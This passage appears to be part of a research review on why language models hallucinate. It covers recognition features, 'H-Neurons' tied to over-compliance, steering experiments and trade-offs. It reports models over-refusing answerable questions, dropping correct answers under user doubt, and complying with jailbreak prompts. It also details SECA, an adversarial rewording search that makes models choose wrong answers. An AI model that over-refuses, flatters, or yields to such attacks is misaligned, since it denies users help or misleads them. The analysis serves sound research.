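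The results of the interventions mostly supported this view. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were large compared with normal activity. The researchers thought they had found only part of the circuit.

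It also examined one natural hallucination. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Asked about a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention. This offers an explanation for invented references, which Kalai and colleagues' singleton rate does not cover well. The author's name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model can't recall a paper. However, this is a single case, and the study deliberately presented examples where its methods had worked.

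Without the chat format, the same model said that Batkin plays pickleball. In this account, the model invents answers by default, and chat training adds the refusal.

### Tests at ordinary strengths

A large change to a latent's value can alter behaviour through mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents at values that occur on real questions.

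They first reproduced the earlier results. The "known" and "unknown" latents separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. Steering with the "unknown" latent at a strength of 400 raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the latent only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points. Most of the original effect seems to come from steering the later tokens as well.

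Che and Li also exchanged values within 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. Giving each known question its partner's value for the "unknown" latent closed only 12% of this gap, or about five questions. The table includes the same test for another signal, the difference between the average hidden states for unknown and known entities. Llama had its own set of 400 pairs.

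| Signal | Model | Share of gap closed by making the known question look unknown | Share closed by making the unknown question look known |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The effects of the single latents were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting a separate refusal direction to its typical level raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at ordinary values.

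In Llama, adding the average difference is almost enough to produce abstention, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it matters more than adding it. These results are hard to reconcile with a single switch that works the same way in every model, but they are compatible with a check that draws on many signals. They also don't contradict the weight-removal experiment, because that experiment deleted a direction everywhere, while Che and Li changed one token at one layer.

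The other failure, a correct warning with too little effect, seems common in Gemma 2 2B. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the model about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. A simple classifier on the hidden states separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Odd spellings could explain some of that separation. But the output of one attention head also distinguished common from obscure real entities almost perfectly, which suggests that familiarity contributes too.

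Adding the average difference between fake and real questions to the hidden states made Gemma refuse less often, which is the opposite of what a working check would do. A direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words, then rotated 15 degrees towards refusal words, raised refusals on plausible-sounding fake questions from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The rotation may not have helped, because the unrotated direction did about as well in an earlier test on 20 fake questions.

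Larger models don't clearly respond better to these interventions. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a latent in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Switching off 200 latents together raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and cut correct ones from 8% to zero. Because only 8% of answers were correct to begin with, this is a poor test of whether the check protects real knowledge, but it shows that an intervention with a statistically strong effect can make hallucination worse.

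### Training the check into the model

Developers could train a model to make better use of its recognition signal. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes CASAL, a method from Meta that does this. It first asks a model each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. The method then averages the hidden states in each group and trains part of one layer to move the groups further apart. For example, if the unknown average minus the known average is (1, 1) and the method multiplies this difference by a strength of 2, the training target for an unknown question at (2, 2) is (4, 4).

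On held-out questions from PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities, training reduced the share of unknown questions that the model attempted from 74% to 23%. The control is fairly selective, since refusals on known questions rose only from 18% to 19%, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. But accuracy on the known questions fell from 91% to 84%. The original refusal rate and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions that the model answered. If so, wrong answers rose from about 9% to 16% of its answers to known questions.

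Yang and colleagues also trained a model on trivia and tested it on questions about Ferrando and colleagues' entities. The share of unknown questions it attempted fell from 51% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy. This would be impressive transfer if the figures are right, but the comparison may contain a copying error. The starting hallucination rate and accuracy match those listed for a different dataset to two decimal places, and another table in the study gives a lower starting accuracy on the entity questions.

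### Familiar names with false answers

A model can recognise Barack Obama and still say that he was born in Chicago. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention to the name in each question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a false answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

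For Llama, standard detectors separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of the associated ones.

The researchers labeled hallucinations as associated when they depended on the name the way correct answers do, so some of this similarity follows from the labels. But the hidden states for the names also had almost the same length before associated hallucinations as before correct answers, and were shorter before unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's false answers overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. A recognition check would therefore miss a larger share of the errors on the subjects people ask about most.

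Of the accounts so far, this is still the strongest case for a separate mechanism, because intervening on recognition signals can move a model between inventing an answer and declining. These interventions point to a mechanism that holds guesses back, but doesn't produce the false answer or make an answer true. Recognition is also close to a measure of difficulty, since Ferrando and colleagues defined an unknown entity as one for which the model got every attribute wrong.

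Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal tied to the answer itself. Among questions that an older Gemma model chose to answer, the best latent distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, but the comparison did not match right and wrong answers for difficulty. The latent also fired on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

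The experiments cover questions about named things, so they apply most directly to made-up names, including invented software packages. They provide little evidence about questions such as 24 = 2p, which contain no name to recognise. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used more varied prompts and also found directions that could change the model's behaviour, but they too studied invented facts about unknown entities.

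## The view that hallucinations are one form of over-compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that one tendency, which they call over-compliance, lies behind four behaviors: making up a birthday for an unknown player, explaining why cats have feathers, dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it, and helping with a harmful request. In each case, the model gives the user what they seem to be asking for. The paper compares this to people lying because they want to be liked.

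In the recognition account, the model answers because its signal of what it has learned is wrong or too weak, whereas in the over-compliance account it may well detect that it lacks the answer and reply anyway because the prompt calls for a reply. If so, the same parts of the model should affect all four behaviours. Gao and colleagues found a small set of neurons that mostly fits this prediction. There is good evidence that such neurons help to predict false answers, but much less evidence that switching them off prevents any.

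### How the neurons are found

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network after its attention part, and the units of this network are its neurons. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 348,160 of them. At token t, neuron j has an activation z_{j,t}, which multiplies a fixed vector w_j. The network's output h_t is the sum of these products over all its neurons. Gao and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution by the length of its own product relative to the length of the total:

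CETT_{j,t} = ‖z_{j,t} w_j‖ / ‖h_t‖

If a neuron adds (0.3, 0.4) and the total is (3, 4), its score is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The score ignores direction, so a neuron that adds (−0.3, −0.4), opposite to the total, also gets 0.1.

The training data came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. This removed most cases decided by luck. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris". For each neuron, the researchers averaged the scores over those tokens and, separately, over the rest.

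A logistic regression learned to separate the answer tokens of false answers (y = 1) from everything else (y = 0), including the answer tokens of true answers. It gives each neuron a weight θ_j, computes a probability p_i for each example, and minimises

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The last term is the L1 penalty. It adds λ for each unit of weight, so a neuron's weight stays at zero unless the neuron improves the fit by more than λ per unit. With λ = 0.5, a neuron that would improve the fit by only 0.3 per unit gets a weight of zero. The H-Neurons are those with a positive weight. They made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in the six models tested.

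Gao and colleagues chose λ partly to keep the model's TriviaQA performance high when they switched the neurons off, so any lack of damage on that test is partly by design. The classifier learned to distinguish questions the model reliably gets right from those it reliably gets wrong, which is close to measuring difficulty. It never had to distinguish compliance from refusal, because the model gave an answer in every training example, and a true answer is as compliant as a false one. The evidence for a link to compliance therefore comes entirely from the interventions.

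### How well they detect false answers

For the test, each model answered new questions once, and the researchers balanced the true and false answers. They also trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
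| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-Neurons beat random neurons by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 on biomedical questions, which were not in the classifier's training data. Random neurons also did better than chance, so some of the information is spread widely through the model.

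One set of questions is about invented entities, such as the manufacturer of "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist. On these questions, the H-Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random neurons, and worse than guessing if this set was also balanced. The alarm threshold may have been wrong for this set, since accuracy depends on it and AUROC does not. The high scores of other models also need some caution, because the only truthful response to such a question is to decline or express doubt, so a classifier can succeed by distinguishing answers from refusals. That may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

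### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off, and 1 leaves it unchanged. They measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, as in the question about cats' feathers (FalseQA)
- following a passage that contains made-up facts (FaithEval, whose own scoring counts this as correct)
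- changing a correct answer to a wrong one after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- giving harmful information in response to prompts designed to get around safety training

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

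The trend had exceptions. Some models became less compliant at intermediate strengths on false premises and harmful requests. In Gemma-3-4B, the tendency to give up correct answers rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong scaling pushes the model's internal states outside their normal range. That is plausible, but it would also make the larger effects harder to interpret.

They used random neurons as a control for detection but not for scaling, so disturbing any few dozen neurons might have had the same effect. Nguyen added the missing control in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on Gemma-3-4B. Raising α from 0 to 3 for 38 H-Neurons increased the share of answers that followed the made-up passages from 64.2% to 70.5%. With eight random sets of 38 neurons, the share stayed at about 66%. Acceptance of false premises rose by 4.8 points, and random sets again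 had almost no effect. So the H-Neurons specifically influence these two behaviours.

That influence is small, and most of it comes from amplification. Compared with the unmodified model, tripling the activations added about 4.5 points on the made-up passages, while switching the neurons off removed less than two. *Week 2*, a progress report from the same project, found that 862 of the 1,000 test questions got the same result at every strength.

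The result for harmful requests held up less well. Gao and colleagues had cut answers off after 256 tokens, and Nguyen at first did the same and found a clear increase. But many answers opened with a disclaimer so long that the cutoff removed the part the judge needed to assess. With full-length answers, the increase was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. A judge using a graded scale did rate the harmful answers as more severe as α rose. Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* concludes that the intervention makes the model follow the content of its prompt more closely and changes the format of its answers, and that it is not "a clean obedience dial".

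### Neurons that predate the assistant

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers train only to continue text. Gao and colleagues took the classifiers from the six chat models and, without retraining the classifiers, applied them to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for every model on all three datasets, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

Chat training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. On a scale where 0 is the most changed neuron and 1 the least, the H-Neurons of Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97. The Gemma and Llama averages were lower but still above 0.58. However, a neuron with the same weights can play a new role, because the parts of the model that supply its inputs may have changed.

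Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise in pretraining, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. This agrees with the argument by Kalai and colleagues, and with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku made up which sport an unknown person played when the prompt lacked the chat format.

The word "over-compliance" fits base models less well, because a base model that completes the line "Answer:" has not been trained to satisfy users. If the same neurons already predict its false answers, they may track missing knowledge, and any effect on compliance may appear later. Alternatively, over-compliance could include any tendency to continue a text in the expected way. This would preserve the hypothesis but make it hard to distinguish from the view that hallucinations are ordinary prediction errors. Running the scaling experiments on base models could help, for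 instance by testing whether amplifying the neurons makes a base model continue a false premise more often.

### Whether the selected neurons are special

An L1 penalty tends to select arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal scores and their weights must add up to 2. The weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. All three options give the same predictions and the same penalty of 2λ, so a small change in the data can decide which neuron counts as an H-Neuron. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, would be lower for the even split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

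Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this problem in Gemma-3-4B. They selected neurons separately on three datasets, repeated the selection on random resamples of the data, and compared the results with an L2 classifier.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Similarity of resampled sets | Share also ranked highly under L2 |
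|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A correlation counts as strong here if its absolute value is above 0.7, and 19 of the 22 selections had one. The similarity of two sets is the number of neurons they share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43.

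No neuron appeared in all three selections. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than expected by chance, while BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The two datasets therefore share a signal, even though the method picked different neurons to represent it.

The number of H-Neurons depends just as much on the method. In Nguyen's replication, loosening the penalty increased the set from 38 to 219 neurons and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. The neuron that had had the largest weight fell to fifth place.

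Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result, with AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open for Gemma-3-4B, and slightly lower ones for MedGemma, a medical version of the model. They report that the first two exceed the original results, but they compare their AUROC's margin above 0.5 with Gao and colleagues' gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over the two classes, was 71.2%, lower than the original 76.9%.

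The signal also seems to be limited to certain kinds of question. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers on five open models and six types of task. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. But the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong label is hardly a hallucination. The other two studies tested transfer between sets of factual questions, which is a fairer test of the hypothesis.

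### Whether suppression reduces hallucination

None of Gao and colleagues' four benchmarks measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. The benchmark on accepting false premises comes closest, since a model that accepts one usually makes up details to support it. The hypothesis most directly predicts that a model will invent fewer answers when the neurons are switched off, but Gao and colleagues don't report a count of invented answers.

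Cavus and colleagues came closer by switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma-3-4B and asking 500 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 0.482, which is more than half of that fall. The difference between the two results is 0.010, or five questions.

They describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but they tested suppression only against the unmodified model. Their results for MedGemma on BioASQ suggest that differences of this size may be noise. Suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy there from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons, which was supposed to be a neutral control, raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large.

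Even a real fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the scoring counted every explicit refusal as wrong. If suppression makes a model less compliant, the model should also decline to answer more often. The following table gives two invented outcomes for the 500 TriviaQA questions, both with the reported accuracy after suppression. For simplicity, it assumes that the model declined no questions before suppression.

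| | Correct | False | Declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 248 | 252 | 0 | 0.496 |
| After, if the model declines more | 236 | 192 | 72 | 0.472 |
| After, if the model only makes more errors | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.472 |

In the first outcome, suppression prevents 60 hallucinations but loses 12 correct answers. In the second, it adds 12 hallucinations. Counting refusals as wrong could therefore explain the fall in accuracy, but only if the model declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, because declining instead of giving a false answer doesn't change accuracy.

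*Do I Really Know?* (2026) offers a simple way to settle this, by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before an intervention and declined afterwards. The count would need a careful definition of declining. When Che and Li rescored one set of steered answers under a different rule, the abstention rate dropped from 92.3% to 79.0%, a much larger change than the one at issue here.

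The scoring rule may also have affected which neurons Cavus and colleagues found. They labelled a question as hallucinated if none of the ten responses matched the correct answer, and refusals did not count as matches. A question that the model declined all ten times would therefore have been labelled as hallucinated. Some of the neurons they found could be associated with refusing, which is the opposite of over-compliance. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding such questions.

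Vaddi and Vaddi measured the error rate directly in three models, using 200 held-out questions for each type of task. Switching off the H-Neurons changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points on average, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points, neither of which was statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not an effective way to control it. Most of the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so the models had little opportunity to decline or to invent anything. Still, if the neurons drove hallucination in general, changing them should have had some visible effect on the trivia questions, and the average shows no sign of one.

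### One tendency or several

The over-compliance hypothesis doesn't depend on these neurons. If a model invents answers and obeys harmful requests for the same reason, then its refusals for lack of knowledge and its refusals on safety grounds should also have something in common.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 213 groups of four similar prompts. In each group, one prompt is a question about something that doesn't exist, one is an inappropriate request about something real, and two are harmless versions that the model can answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless prompts from the average for the refused ones. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

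They also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line midway between the two, and a part at right angles to it. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the shared part has length √((1 + c)/2). For c = 0.75 this is 0.94, which is in the middle of the range they report. Two unrelated directions, with c = 0, would still give 0.71, so 0.94 indicates less agreement than it seems to. The cosine similarity is the better guide, and it does indicate a substantial overlap.

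The overlap was uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The differences between the two kinds became pronounced in the final layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model's processing first determines whether it refuses, and then on what grounds. If the first step favoured refusal too weakly, the model could both invent answers and comply with harmful requests, much as the hypothesis predicts. But the models refused every prompt in the study, so it can't show whether a weak first step causes hallucinations.

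Other evidence points the opposite way. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards more truthful answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. If false answers and harmful answers both came from over-compliance, this should have made the model refuse harmful requests more often. It refused them less often, as it did under two existing methods for improving truthfulness. Mild steering made little difference, but the strongest setting eliminated most of the refusals.

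Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the attention heads that promote false answers and those that promote refusal, so steering that weakens the first group also weakens the second. Perhaps a model has to be more forthcoming to correct a popular misconception, but less forthcoming to admit ignorance about an unknown person. If so, "hallucination" would cover errors that are related to compliance in opposite ways, and no single adjustment could reduce them all.

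Sycophancy may also have more than one component. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found a direction that changed how often a model agreed with a user's false claims but had almost no effect on how often it agreed with true ones. This counts against a general tendency to agree, but it is compatible with a narrower tendency to agree when the user is wrong. Showing that H-Neurons encode the narrower tendency would require scaling them and measuring responses to both true and false premises, and to both justified and unjustified corrections. On all four of their benchmarks, Gao and colleagues measured only compliance that they regard as excessive.

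### The cost of suppressing hallucination

If the same neurons affect all four behaviours, adjusting them might change hallucination, but it would change the other three as well. Some of these side effects would be welcome, since few users want a model that gives up correct answers or helps with harmful requests. But useful behaviour also depends on compliance, because a model has to accept true premises, use the documents it receives and revise its answer when a user is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply scaling the neurons up or down is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

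Work on sycophancy illustrates the risk. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that training models to resist unsupported pressure often made them less responsive to genuine evidence, and that this trade-off could persist even when the training aimed for both resistance and responsiveness. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy reduced a model's agreement with well-established facts from 100% to 70% when the prompt was neutral. The loss was only 3% with the casual prompts that the researchers had used to find the steering direction, so testing only on similar prompts would have missed most of the damage.

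The most common side effect of reducing hallucination is that models decline questions they could have answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B described the same share of entities correctly, 38.8%. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Abstaining looks like a clear gain here, because Llama made far fewer errors and gave just as many correct answers. But three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions or more. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from an earlier benchmark, in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate on one task but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

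These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show what happens when someone suppresses hallucination in a single model. Nguyen's project tested this with an established method that steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers. The method raised Gemma-3-4B's multiple-choice score by 6.3 points, but when the model had to write its own answers to factual questions, it often hedged instead of answering. Restricting the steering to the first three tokens of the reply reduced the hedging and kept about 90% of the multiple-choice gain, but did not make the written answers more accurate. *Core story*, another page from the project, reports a loss of 5.8 points on held-out TriviaQA questions.

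Yang and colleagues' CASAL training, however, barely raised refusals on known questions. It contrasts known questions with unknown ones, whereas H-Neuron scaling applies the same factor to every prompt, whether or not the model can answer it correctly.

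## Whether ordinary rewording is enough to trigger hallucinations

People rarely type gibberish into a chatbot, but they often reword questions. Liang, the lead researcher on SECA, gives the example of a student who asks a maths question and then restates it more clearly. If that restatement can turn a correct answer into a false one, the adversarial-example view matters for ordinary users as well as for people who defend models against attackers.

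Rewording a prompt clearly can trigger hallucinations, at least in the models researchers have tested. How often this happens in ordinary use is much less certain, because most of the studies search through many wordings and count the worst one, and some of the "rewordings" are actually different questions.

### How SECA finds a rewording

Earlier attacks are hard to interpret because they use gibberish, order the model to answer falsely or change the question. Liang and colleagues designed SECA to avoid all three. Changes to the question can be subtle. For example, asking for the value of 2p instead of p in 24 = 2p changes the answer from 12 to 24. A text-similarity measure would probably miss that, so SECA requires the two questions to be equivalent.

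The search looks for the prompt x that maximises

log P(y* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

x₀ is the original question, and y* is the letter of the wrong option to which the model assigns the highest probability. SE is 1 if a checker model judges the two questions equivalent and 0 if not. X is the set of prompts that a proposer model writes. The search does not test whether prompts are coherent, on the assumption that a language model's rewordings will be.

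Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each of the three best prompts so far. Randomly chosen verbs and styles in its instructions, such as "creative" or "linguistically rich", keep the rewordings from being too alike.
2. The search computes how probable each rewording makes the wrong option, and keeps those that beat the current best.
3. The checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares the survivors with the original question. Each must entail the other, and the new question must add nothing, omit nothing, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer.
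4. The three best prompts go into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

In the algebra example, the options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and the target wrong answer is 8. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives 8 a probability of 0.01 on the original question and 0.005, 0.04 and 0.30 on three rewordings. The search drops the first rewording because it makes 8 less likely. If the third has changed 2p to 3p, the checker should reject it, because 8 is then the correct answer. The search continues from the second, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

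In the reply that Liang and colleagues print, the model chooses 8 and gives the explanation 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8. The explanation includes the right answer but ends with 8, which the model had already chosen. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model has to choose a letter before it does any working.

### How often the rewordings succeed

An attack counts as successful if the model chooses a wrong option and GPT-4.1 then judges its explanation to be false or unfaithful to the prompt. The main measure is the share of questions on which this happens at least once in 30 tries. Rewording raised this share from 48.20% to 80.29% for Llama-3-3B, from 63.52% to 81.24% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.19% to 36.86% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates come from a comparison with GCG, which, according to an appendix, used 218 of the 347 test questions.

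The starting rates for the Llama models look strangely high for questions the models supposedly know because the answers are randomly sampled many times. If a model draws a wrong answer 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 30 tries is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. A user who asks once faces a much smaller risk. The table shows both measures for all seven models, as percentages averaged over the test's 16 subjects with equal weight.

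| Model | Original, 1 try | Reworded, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6 | 28.8 | 55.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1 | 16.9 | 6.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1 | 24.5 | 5.0 | 34.6 |

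The single-try columns are more relevant to ordinary use. GPT-4o-Mini almost never fails on the original wording but fails 18% of the time on the reworded one. When a rewording makes GPT-4o-Mini fail at all, it does so in about two-thirds of tries, so it has often changed the model's most likely answer. For Llama-3-3B the figure is 28%, so rewording mostly raises the chance of an occasional wrong answer.

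GPT-4, a larger model, was no safer. On about 100 of the questions, its single-try rate rose from about 1% to 29%, and allowing 30 tries raised the 29% only to 34%.

GCG did worse than no attack, with 30-try rates of 6.26%, 9.86% and 0.57% for the three models in the comparison. Liang and colleagues explain that GCG starts by adding gibberish to the question, which makes the chosen wrong option less likely, and the search never makes up for that drop. But they ran it with only 32 candidates per round, compared with 1,024 in *LLM Lies*, so a more thorough search might have done better.

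Rewording had less effect in several subjects that depend on recall. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the 30-try rate rose from 4% to 52% in mathematics but only from 0% to 5% in international law. This is some evidence against the idea that hallucinations come from missing facts, since solving 24 = 2p requires few facts.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the explanations by type and found that most were factuality hallucinations. For this analysis, they supplied the wrong letter themselves and let the model continue from it. The result therefore describes how models justify a wrong answer once it has been given, but not how often a rewording leads them to give one.

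### Whether SECA's rewordings keep the meaning

SECA's rewordings have an equivalence error of almost zero, but this score comes from the same checker that approved them. Two human annotators were stricter, accepting 77.4% and 67.7% of the approved rewordings. The published figures fit a sample of 52 rewordings, of which the checker approved 31, and the annotators accepted 24 and 21 of those.

Rewording a question repeatedly can change its meaning. One printed series starts with a question about the wild progenitor of maize, but after a few steps the question is about an "ancient" plant and no longer mentions that it is wild. "Ancient" is misleading because the usual answer, teosinte, still grows wild today.

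Flawed rewordings may inflate the success rate. GPT-4.1 judges the explanation against the reworded question, so a correct answer to an altered question shouldn't count as a success. But the altered question may be vaguer or harder, and the search favours any rewording that makes the wrong option more likely. If a third of the rewordings were invalid and succeeded as often as the valid ones, replacing them with the original question would reduce Qwen-2.5-7B's rise from 27 percentage points to about 18. If the invalid ones succeeded more often than the valid ones, the rise would be smaller still.

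The size of the search matters even more when judging ordinary use. With nine new rewordings per round, SECA can try 270 wordings of each question. If each wording independently had a 0.1% chance of changing the model's answer, SECA would find at least one that did for 24% of questions, which is as high as most of the single-try rates in the table. Real rewordings aren't independent, and SECA builds on its best ones, so this calculation can't give the true rate for an average wording, but it does show that the rate could be tiny.

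Users also don't choose their words the way SECA does. A proposer told to be sophisticated will write longer and more elaborate questions than most people type. Liang and colleagues could learn a lot from their existing data by reporting how often the first nine rewordings of each question change the answer, before any selection takes place.

### Rewriting a question without searching

*The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of rewording questions without selecting the versions that cause failures. GPT-4o rewrites each TruthfulQA question using six guidelines that make it harder to read, less formal and less concrete. The method doesn't aim for a particular false answer. GPT-4o then scores each reply for hallucination from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst.

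| Target model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.89 | 6.09 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.23 | 5.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.94 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.45 | 4.13 |

Many of the rewritten questions probably don't mean the same as the originals, which makes these increases less alarming. Wang and colleagues measured the questions' similarity to the originals, but did not test whether they were equivalent. Similarity averaged 0.66, on a scale where identical questions score 1 and random ones scored 0.07. One example in the paper turns "What is the best medicine?" into a question about whether the most effective remedy is still undiscovered. Another turns a question about what type of person can die many times into one about giving a gentleman a length of twine, which points to a different proverb. A sensible answer to either rewritten question would not match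 the reference answer for the original. Other examples are fair, such as a question about swimming after a meal that is only reworded more pompously.

The guidelines differ greatly in effect. When Wang and colleagues applied only those that reduce concreteness, the average score was 6.25, close to the 6.65 for all six. Reducing formality alone gave 4.40, and reducing readability alone gave 3.97. The original questions averaged 3.38 in the main test, although the two tests seem to have used different samples. So complicated sentences alone may do little harm. Most of the effect comes from replacing plain terms with metaphors, emojis and spellings that use numbers for letters. These replacements are also the most likely to change a question's meaning.

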